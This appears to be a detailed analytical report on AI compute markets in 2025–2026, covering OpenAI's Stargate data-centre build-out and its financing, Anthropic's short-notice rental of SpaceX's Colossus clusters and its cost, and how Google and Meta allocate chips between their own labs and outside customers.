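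Suppose the chips cost $10 billion and the subsidiary borrows $8 billion, which it repays at $1.6 billion a year for five years, plus interest. The customer pays $3 billion a year, and power, space and staff cost $0.6 billion a year. That leaves $2.4 billion a year, enough to cover the repayment and up to 10% interest in the first year.

If the customer goes bankrupt after two years, the subsidiary still owes $4.8 billion. It can look for a new customer, but if rents have halved it will have only $0.9 billion a year left after running costs, which won't cover the principal repayments, let alone the interest. The neocloud then has to find the rest elsewhere or let the lenders take the chips. It may also owe rent on the building for years.

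The effect of an OpenAI default would depend on its cause. If OpenAI ran out of money while other labs were short of compute, a rival could rent the chips at once and the lenders might lose nothing. The default could then move compute that is already running from one frontier lab to another much faster than anyone could build a new data centre. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, rental prices would fall too, and CoreWeave's other customers might fail at the same time.

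In November 2025, investors paid about $6.40 a year to insure $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default, six times what they paid to insure Oracle's.

### Ten gigawatts signed, far less running

At Stargate's launch, OpenAI set out to secure ten gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. On 29 April 2026, it announced that it had already passed that goal, having added more than three gigawatts in the previous 90 days, two of them from Amazon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that OpenAI was counting signed contracts.

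Much less capacity was running. Twelve days earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had estimated that the seven US sites then in the programme had 0.6 gigawatts working, all of it in Abilene, out of more than nine gigawatts planned.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Running, April 2026 | Planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | Q3 2026 |
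| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 0 | 2.0 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 0 | 2.2 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 0 | 1.2 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 0 | 1.3 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 0 | 1.4 GW | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | 0 | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown |

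These figures include cooling and other overheads. The four Oracle sites outside Abilene total 6.9 gigawatts. At Shackelford, 1.4 of the 2.0 gigawatts goes to equipment. At that ratio, the four sites would have about 4.8 gigawatts for equipment, close to the 4.5 gigawatts in Oracle's contract.

Besides the 0.6 gigawatts, OpenAI was using chips at Microsoft, CoreWeave and elsewhere. The ten gigawatts also covers more than these seven sites. Bloomberg noted that "Stargate" had by then become a brand for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans. Still, only about one-fifteenth of the capacity planned at the seven sites was available in April.

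Abilene had about 0.5 million H100e in April and has since grown to about 1.02 million. In its November statement, Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete", which is slightly behind Epoch AI's projection. Oracle also expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at Shackelford within weeks.

Construction at Shackelford started in the third quarter of 2025. If the handover happens on time, the first chips will have taken about a year and a half, and the full site should take more than three years. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy aimed to build faster in Milam County. It started in the same quarter, and regulatory filings pointed to delivery of the first building by October 2026. The building will then need chips and testing, so even this "fast-build" design takes more than a year.

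At least three sites will generate their own power from natural gas, which avoids the long wait for a grid connection but probably makes them more expensive.

### Delays and capacity that changed hands

OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. They dropped the plan in early March 2026, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, gave a different but compatible explanation, saying that the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

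Meta considered taking the site, and Nvidia helped arrange Meta's talks with Crusoe. Microsoft took over the project instead, as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026). Crusoe announced the deal on 27 March, three weeks after news of OpenAI's withdrawal. Microsoft, formerly OpenAI's exclusive supplier, will have two buildings next to OpenAI's eight.

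The site changed hands in only three weeks because nobody had to remove a customer or reprogram any chips. Getting the chips in place will take far longer. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects about 1.5 million H100e there in the fourth quarter of 2027, at a cost of $25.5 billion, and lists Microsoft as the likely user. That is more compute than OpenAI has in its own buildings next door. The market reassigned the site to a rival, so the deal did not concentrate compute in the leading lab.

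OpenAI also pulled back abroad. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

In the summer of 2026 New Mexico's state land commissioner rejected part of the plans for Project Jupiter. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay payments because of an event outside its control. The notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule. Some investors briefly demanded higher returns on the debt of other data centres where Oracle would be the tenant, and by November the Jupiter loan was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky.

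The notice showed that even a firm lease can be disputed when a building is late. If Oracle can postpone its rent, the developer and its banks must bear the cost of the delay. Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, warned that if one element of these arrangements fails, backers and insurers can face losses. A portfolio manager quoted by Peck was more positive, because a company that can withhold rent on an unfinished building is a safer borrower for bondholders.

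Local politics may delay more sites, since a zoning decision can hold up a project for months even when the lab has plenty of money and willing lenders. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the campus in Michigan.

### Can OpenAI pay?

By November 2025, OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to energy and computing power, and it expected about $20 billion of revenue that year. HSBC calculated that even with more than $200 billion of revenue by 2030, OpenAI would still need another $207 billion of funding. A Financial Times analysis, which Edwards describes, put the debt of OpenAI's partners at $96 billion, although $38 billion was still under negotiation.

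Like Anthropic's total, though, the $1.4 trillion covered many years of spending, and OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly. It reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the level of a year earlier. At the end of September, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's losses have also grown, though more slowly than its revenue. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, and OpenAI was still spending more than $2 for every dollar it earned. Payments under the $300 billion Oracle contract had not yet begun.

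A rough sum shows how much more it needs. Oracle's contract averages $60 billion a year, the Azure commitment perhaps $30 billion to $35 billion, and CoreWeave's contracts between $4 billion and $5 billion. Together they would take about $95 billion to $100 billion a year at full rate, or twice OpenAI's current revenue, before it paid Amazon, Google or its own staff. Anthropic faces annual bills of a similar size, but its third-quarter revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's and its adjusted margin was positive. (The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison.)

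The latest figures are less encouraging than the third quarter's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had not risen in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. Two months is a short time, but OpenAI's plans depend on very fast growth.

OpenAI needs investors until its revenue catches up with its spending. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That $11 billion would cover about one quarter's loss at the recent rate. At the same valuation, selling new shares worth 5% of the company would raise about $60 billion, enough for an average year of payments to Oracle. OpenAI has put off its public offering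 until 2027, so for now it must raise this money privately.

Delays in building data centres may help OpenAI. It probably pays Oracle only for capacity that is ready, so its bill should rise gradually as sites open through 2028. Oracle can less easily wait, because it is borrowing now to build the sites. If OpenAI's growth stalled for a year, its investors could refuse to put in more money, but Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords.

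## Anthropic's purchases of capacity at short notice in 2026

Most of the capacity Anthropic and OpenAI have signed for is unfinished. In May 2026, however, Anthropic rented an already running cluster from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose xAI lab makes the Grok chatbot and competes directly with Anthropic. The deal is the clearest example of how working compute can pass from one frontier lab to another.

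### From shortage to working chips

Anthropic ran short of compute because demand grew much faster than it had planned. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei told developers on 6 May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. Tenfold annual growth multiplies demand by about 1.8 over three months, and 80-fold growth triples it, so by the end of March Anthropic had roughly 70% more demand than it had planned for.

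Anthropic responded to the compute shortage by rationing access to Claude. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes aggressive caps on how much developers could use Claude and a shift towards charging by usage. The investor Tomasz Tunguz blamed the shortage for outages at Anthropic (Tunguz, 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*).

The ordinary rental market could not fill a gap of this size. In April the chip research firm SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked were sold out. *The Great GPU Shortage*, the firm's report, says customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

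On 6 May Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It expected to get more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100e at the end of 2025, so this contract added more than a quarter to that total.

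Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on most paid plans for Claude Code, its programming tool, on the day of the announcement. It attributed the increase partly to its other recent compute deals, so the new limits don't prove that the SpaceX chips were already in use.

The talks seem to have been short, though neither company has disclosed when they began. In February Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic". In May he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with its senior staff, had been impressed, and was then willing to lease them Colossus 1.

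SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed over the capacity, then the full $1.25 billion per month. The lead time was therefore a few weeks for the first chips and perhaps two months for all of them. The fastest large delivery under Anthropic's long contracts was nearly a gigawatt that Amazon promised in April to supply by the end of the year, about eight months after signing. SpaceX could deliver faster because the chips already had power and networking, and Anthropic already had software for Nvidia GPUs.

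The site had a poor reputation. SpaceX had at first run the site's gas turbines without air-pollution permits, and the programmer Simon Willison thought signing up with this data centre looked really bad (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Anthropic went ahead with the deal and expanded it within weeks. By 12 June it covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a newer and larger site nearby.

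### Why SpaceX rented to a rival

Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that SpaceX's Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Axios also cites a report that SpaceX was getting only 11% of the potential performance out of its chips. That doesn't mean 89% of the chips were idle, because even busy chips run well below their peak, and inefficient software may explain part of the figure.

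Musk's explanation was that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. The two sites together had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1 was more than half of that. But SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e, so it was giving up less than a fifth of its planned capacity.

The timing also suited SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in June and hoped to raise about $75 billion. A half-used data centre might have forced it to write off billions of dollars, and a paying tenant removed that risk. Some observers also saw a personal motive, since Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, but the financial reasons were enough to explain the deal.

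Musk said publicly that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison noted that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX may not need such a condition, because the contract lets it leave for any reason after the first few months.

The deal raised doubts about whether SpaceX still wanted to compete in AI. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggested that xAI might be "waving the white flag". Willison at first thought this was a misconception, because xAI was keeping Colossus 2 for itself. In June he added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too, and that Google had also become a customer.

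SpaceX planned to use its data centres for its own models and also rent them out, which it called a "dual monetization strategy", according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Reveals Anthropic's $15 Billion Annual Compute Deal*. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than it earned from its Starlink internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in that quarter. If all of that was for compute, renting to a rival lab brought in about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue.

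### Ninety days' notice

The June terms ran until May 2029, but after the first three months either side could end them on 90 days' notice. SpaceX had asked for this option. Musk explained that he "thought we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

The exit clause also helped SpaceX's lawyers when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contracts publicly. SpaceX replied that it didn't have to, because its business did not depend on them. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), quotes the reply as saying that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had an obvious interest in giving that answer, but it was probably true because so many clouds were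 sold out.

The companies have since changed the terms substantially:

| Source of the terms | Most Anthropic would pay | Monthly fee at full delivery | First date for giving notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 |
| Draft of Anthropic's prospectus, September 2026 | $84.5 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
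| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion | January and March 2027 |

The September figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw, as the Chinese journalist 龙 reported in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The October figures cover two agreements, so there are two dates.

The $120.5 billion is a ceiling, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that the companies can reduce or cancel it under certain conditions. Anthropic's firm obligation is much smaller. It expects to have all the capacity in December 2026. If it gave notice as early as possible, it could leave the first agreement in early April 2027 and the second around the end of May. Six months at $3.1 billion a month would cost $18.6 billion, about 15% of the ceiling, and the minimum from December is lower because the first agreement would end sooner.

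Neither company has disclosed how many chips the larger fee pays for. At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. But SpaceX probably raised its price as the market tightened, so the actual number may be much lower.

The later notice dates protect both companies through the winter, but after that Anthropic has a timing problem. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points out that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still fall through, for instance because a supplier has yet to raise money or obtain permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. SpaceX can give notice nine months earlier, and Anthropic would then have only 90 days to replace a large part of its compute.

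Anthropic may be the one to end the SpaceX contracts. It says it intends to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centres open, and Cape Fear Advisors assumes that it would drop the SpaceX contracts first.

The clause affects the price even if neither company leaves. If rents fall, Anthropic can threaten to leave unless SpaceX charges less, and if they rise, SpaceX can threaten to end the contract unless Anthropic pays more. Anthropic can't make that threat under its ten-year contract with Amazon, but it also can't lose that capacity at three months' notice.

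### The bill for the third quarter

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $9.86 billion, while revenue rose 47%. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter jump in costs mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on compute under short-term commitments. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't name the suppliers.

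SpaceX was almost certainly the main supplier. Its accounts show $5.03 billion in fees for the quarter from the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, compared with the $3.75 billion that would have been due at the June rate of $1.25 billion a month. The fees averaged about $1.68 billion a month, which is consistent with a monthly bill rising from $1.25 billion towards $3.1 billion. The quarterly total also nearly equals Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but does not treat the two sums as the same money, because neither company's filing links them.

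Anthropic's short-term purchases almost certainly include at least some of the SpaceX fees. If the two were separate, they would come to $10.03 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic was reportedly spending around $3 billion a quarter. If long-term suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft still cost at least that much, no more than $1.9 billion of the SpaceX fees could fall outside the short-term total, and at least $3.1 billion must be inside it.

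This depends on Bloomberg having identified the customer correctly. TechCrunch linked Anthropic's weaker margins to smaller clouds such as Nscale, as Dina reported. Those clouds may account for some of the money, but very little if nearly all the SpaceX fees count as short-term.

Anthropic has not disclosed how much extra it paid for short-term compute, but its results allow a rough estimate. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on compute. At that rate, its third-quarter revenue would have required $8.15 billion of compute, but it spent $1.7 billion more. If higher prices for short-term compute explain the whole difference, that capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the premium was about 50%.

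The true premium could be higher, since Anthropic's efficiency gains during the quarter should have lowered its costs. It could also be lower, since some of the new chips may have gone to research, which doesn't bring in revenue straight away.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Without the estimated $1.7 billion premium, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, even after a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

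Paying the premium may still have been sensible. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from one quarter to the next and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.26 of extra revenue. That return was lower than before, but turning customers away could have cost Anthropic more, especially if they had gone to OpenAI. A lab with slower growth would have found the same deal much harder to justify.

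### How the price compares with the market

The June terms give a rough price per chip. If the $1.25 billion monthly fee paid only for the 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 per H100e-hour, based on an average month of 730 hours. This overestimates the price because the fee also covered about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2.

If each of those GPUs is at least as powerful as an H100, the price was at most $4.23. If they are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each counts as roughly 2.5 H100e and the price was about $3.04.

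Hourly rental prices changed a lot during 2026. The table uses Tunguz for April, 정 for August and September, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) for October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) for November.

| Date in 2026 | H100, per hour | B200 (Blackwell), per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | | $4.08 |
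| Early August | $2.69 | |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Mid-October | $2.74 in transactions, $3.53 advertised | |
| 28 November | | $9.52 |

The April price was 48% higher than 60 days before. By late November a B200 cost more than twice as much as in April, although the figures come from different indexes, so the exact rise is uncertain. In the October row, advertised H100 prices were 29% above actual transaction prices, which shows how much the method of measuring prices matters.

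The price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose between August and September, apparently because companies that couldn't get enough newer chips had turned to it instead. Old chips normally get cheaper when better ones arrive.

Suppose the chips at Colossus 1 would rent for the H100 price per H100e, and those at Colossus 2 for the B200 price. At the August H100 price and the April B200 price, the capacity in the June contract would cost about $0.90 billion a month. Anthropic's fee was nearly 40% higher. At the September prices, the same capacity would cost $1.24 billion a month, almost exactly Anthropic's fee.

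This calculation is crude, because the same series has no published price for May and a customer renting hundreds of thousands of chips would normally expect a discount on hourly rates. Still, it is consistent with Epoch AI's suggestion in May that Anthropic might be paying a large premium. It also shows how quickly a rising market can make an expensive contract look ordinary, and why SpaceX might have wanted a higher price when the companies amended the deal.

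By the end of November, it was less clear which way rental prices were heading. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of supply in recent weeks. EconoTimes reports that the rental price of the B200 rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November, while that of the more powerful B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. Both accounts could be right, because sellers can have unsold servers in one part of the market while particular chips stay scarce in another. If rents fall widely, Anthropic will soon be able to use its exit clause to bargain.

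### Who lost capacity or paid more

xAI gave up the most compute, though it may not have missed much of it. Some of its customers did lose a service. The night before the Anthropic announcement, xAI told developers that it would shut down eight Grok models in less than two weeks. They included Grok 4.1 Fast, which it had released only the previous November. One developer who had just spent time and money moving to that model promised never to depend on xAI's products again. Willison wondered whether the models had been running on Colossus 1, but xAI hasn't confirmed it.

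Elsewhere, customers without long contracts paid more. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Tunguz expected start-ups to compete increasingly on access to infrastructure, which favours those with the most money. According to him, even OpenAI had to drop products because it lacked compute.

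Companies that had reserved chips before prices rose were in a much better position. SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. Subletting moves existing compute to whoever will pay most, without the original supplier breaking a contract. It was happening on a small scale in April, and nobody has published figures for how much compute was sublet.

Anthropic's growth probably contributed to the higher prices, but the Colossus deal may have held them down at first. If SpaceX had kept its spare chips idle, Anthropic would have been bidding for the same few clusters as everyone else. Smaller customers would have gained more if SpaceX had offered them the capacity, but renting to Anthropic alone was simpler and gave SpaceX a well-known customer just before its share sale.

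By September, Google and the start-up Reflection AI were also renting from SpaceX, so Anthropic's later expansion took capacity that others wanted. That makes it harder to describe as a use for idle chips. The expansion moved compute towards one of the two leading labs, whereas Microsoft had gained a site when OpenAI withdrew from the Abilene expansion.

The original deal was quick because SpaceX had little use for the cluster. Axios argued that Musk wouldn't have rented it to a competitor if Grok had been as short of compute as Claude. A lab that needed all its chips would have asked for a far higher price or refused.

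## Google and Meta, which own compute and also run AI labs

SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 when it had chips to spare, but Google rents chips to Anthropic even though it has been short of compute for several quarters and Anthropic's Claude competes with Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Meta uses its chips for its own lab and social networks, and has rented more from other companies since late 2025. Managers at Google and Meta decide who gets chips, but the price outsiders would pay affects their decisions.

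### How Google divides its chips

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has disclosed only roughly how it divides its machine-learning compute. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that just over half would in 2026. It is unclear whether she was measuring electricity, money or computing power.

The cloud half does not all go to outsiders, because it includes the chips that run Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much of each half serves DeepMind's models. Its central estimates imply this division at the end of 2025:

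| Use | Share of Google's running AI compute |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's research, and Gemini for consumers | 28% |
| Gemini for business customers, through Google Cloud | 18% |
| Outside tenants and other companies' models, through Google Cloud | 32% |
| Search, advertising and other products | 22% |

DeepMind and its models therefore get about 46%, but this estimate involves a lot of guesswork, and the plausible range is 32% to 67%. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure, because it would leave only 10% for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business.

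Alphabet's accounts also suggest that DeepMind gets a large share of the company's compute. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google pays less for its own chips than OpenAI pays for rented ones, so the same money probably bought DeepMind more compute.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described how Google allocates its compute in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. His division balances selling Gemini directly, building it into other products and renting out plain computing power. Executives meet regularly with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, to weigh these uses against DeepMind's research and the consumer products. Pichai spends an hour each week on who gets the TPUs, down to individual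 projects and teams.

### The price of keeping a chip

When Google gives DeepMind an hour on a chip, it loses the rent another customer would have paid. This opportunity cost can be much larger than the cost of running the chip. Google designs its own TPUs and doesn't pay another cloud company's profit margin, so by Epoch AI's reasoning, Google's cost is under $1 per H100-equivalent hour.

The rent it forgoes depends on the market. In August 2025, customers could rent Nvidia chips on long contracts for about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. A year later, Google itself agreed to pay far more, renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour.

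Suppose Google gives DeepMind another 100,000 H100e for a year. Providing them would cost less than $0.9 billion. Renting them out instead would bring in $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion at the 2025 prices, or $3.9 billion at the price Google pays SpaceX. The last figure is probably too high for TPUs, which fewer customers can use, and for long contracts, which are cheaper per hour.

In July 2026 Pichai told investors that Google had some extremely large cloud customers to support, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026). He said the extra capacity could be very expensive for a few months, but the contracts would pay off over their full length. He also said on the call that Google was putting a lot of compute into Gemini 4. Google has not said that the SpaceX chips replaced TPUs it gave to DeepMind, but renting them let it serve cloud customers and its own lab at the same time.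 The rental costs $11 billion a year, about 11% of Google Cloud's revenue at its second-quarter rate.

### Why Google rents to Anthropic

The most obvious reason is money. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed Google Cloud's 82% revenue growth that quarter to demand for AI infrastructure and services. The division's order backlog reached $514 billion, and the minimum Anthropic must pay Google by 2033 equals nearly a quarter of that.

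In April 2026, Berman asked Kurian in *Google Cloud CEO* why Google didn't keep its chips for itself. If the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) wins, selling compute to rivals looks like a mistake. Kurian replied, "You have to make money to fund all of this." He added that Google always balances what it rents out against its own needs.

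Even Alphabet, Google's parent, can no longer build at its current pace using only the cash from its operations. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets, 21% more than its operations brought in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter, and its plan for the year called for at least another $63 billion of spending by the end of December.

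Another reason, Kurian told Stratechery, is that outside customers let Google order more TPUs, which gets it better terms from suppliers. He said they can also use chips at night, when people ask chatbots and search engines fewer questions. The larger orders might explain a contract of more than seven years, but the spare night-time hours don't.

Google also owns part of Anthropic. Gains on Anthropic and other holdings helped quadruple Alphabet's net profit to about $112 billion in the second quarter, according to 新浪网's *谷歌盘后大跌近4%！上调全年资本开支预期！* (2026), while its operating profit was $40.8 billion. Google can't spend such gains on data centres until it sells the shares, but they give it a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

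Google's stake in Anthropic and the rent Anthropic pays it are a hedge. Google fell behind when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and 财新网's *印度裔掌门人皮查伊与谷歌的AI赌局* (2026) describes reorganising DeepMind and spending nearly $200 billion a year as an attempt to catch up. If that fails and Claude takes Gemini's customers, Google still earns from the chips that Claude runs on. Kurian told Stratechery that he doesn't see this competition as zero-sum.

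Besides renting out its own data centres, Google had promised by July 2026 to cover up to $44 billion of rent on buildings it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes these promises as a way to sell TPUs. Google has also begun selling TPUs for customers to install themselves (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*).

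### What DeepMind gives up

In October 2025 Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs, according to Google's *Q3 earnings call*. If all of them were TPUv7s, they would equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute for all of DeepMind's work at the end of that year. The deal takes less compute than this from DeepMind, because Google would not have ordered so many chips without a customer to pay for them.

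Much of the compute Anthropic rents also goes into building better models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic did not break the spending down by supplier, but it can use Google's chips to develop the models that compete with Gemini.

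Google's executives have given different accounts of whether its cloud business and AI research compete for compute. In April Kurian told Stratechery it was "overly simplistic" to think that compute for one use must come from another. In October Pichai said that it does. In an interview summarised by EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), he said that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for Google's chips and that the cloud business is "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result. Kurian was trying to reassure cloud customers just before his annual conference, and Pichai was trying to reassure people who doubted Google's commitment to frontier AI. Pichai's account is more believable, though, because he was admitting that Google was giving up revenue.

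The doubts came partly from an argument, popular with investment banks and set out in 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, that small, cheap models are good enough for most businesses. On this view, Google should stop spending billions on frontier models, rent out all its TPUs at high prices and become the next Nvidia. Pichai replied that a company at the frontier sees new abilities early and can prepare for them. He also argued that labs now use each model to help build the next, so a lab with a mediocre model falls further behind. Google's engineers submitted 30% more code in the four weeks after the release of Gemini 4 Argon and undid about a third fewer changes, according to 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发* (2026).

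Pichai did not say how much revenue Google gave up or how many chips moved. The policy seems to affect mainly new customers, since he said Google's plans take existing commitments into account. Anyone now trying to secure capacity for 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult".

### Meta's chips and Meta's rentals

Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and had no cloud business. Its lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, competes for chips mainly with Meta's recommender systems, the models that choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Many of these models now need thousands of GPUs to train.

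Meta has to estimate what a chip is worth in a recommender system because there is no market price for that use. It must predict how much longer people will scroll, and how many more ads they will click, if the model is bigger. The estimate matters because Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year. In early 2025 Meta expected most of that year's capital spending to go to this core business.

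Later that year Meta hired heavily for its AI lab, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about half of Meta's running compute at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of a third to four-fifths.

Renting let Meta expand its AI lab without taking as many chips from its recommender systems. Meta's reported deals include $14.2 billion with CoreWeave through 2031, $10 billion over six years with Google, $3 billion over five years with the cloud company Nebius, and perhaps $20 billion with Oracle. If the Oracle deal also lasts six years, the four deals total $7 billion to $8 billion a year. At 2025 prices, that would be enough to rent 500,000 to 750,000 H100e, compared with about 1.7 million running in Meta's own fleet.

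The chips Meta rented from CoreWeave were slow to arrive. The deal became public in September 2025, but CoreWeave's accounts show that in early 2026 Meta was still paying at most a third of the full yearly rate.

By the summer Meta seemed to have too much of one kind of compute and too little of another. In June Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it couldn't supply enough, and Meta told its staff to use the model sparingly (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). Days later a decision by Zuckerberg sent AI shares down, and a 每经网 headline reported Wall Street analysts' view that Meta had surplus compute but the market as a whole did not. In September Epoch AI still wrote only that Meta might begin selling capacity during 2026.

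Both reports can be true, because Meta's staff wanted a rival's model, and spare chips don't help with that unless the rival agrees to run its model on them. A company in that position has good reason to rent out its chips.

### Would owners stop selling in a takeoff?

Berman's question to Kurian is harder to answer for a takeoff, when extra chips could speed up the research that makes the next system better and a lead of a few months might become permanent. A chip could then be worth far more to its owner's lab than any rent, and an owner that kept selling compute would be helping a rival to win. On this argument, Google would keep all its compute, and Anthropic would lose one of its largest suppliers when it needed compute most.

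Kurian's answer about funding is a weak reply to this. Rent pays for new data centres, but Pichai says these take two to three years from decision to operation, which is too long to help in a short takeoff. Pichai's policy also shows that Google will give up revenue to support its lab even in ordinary times.

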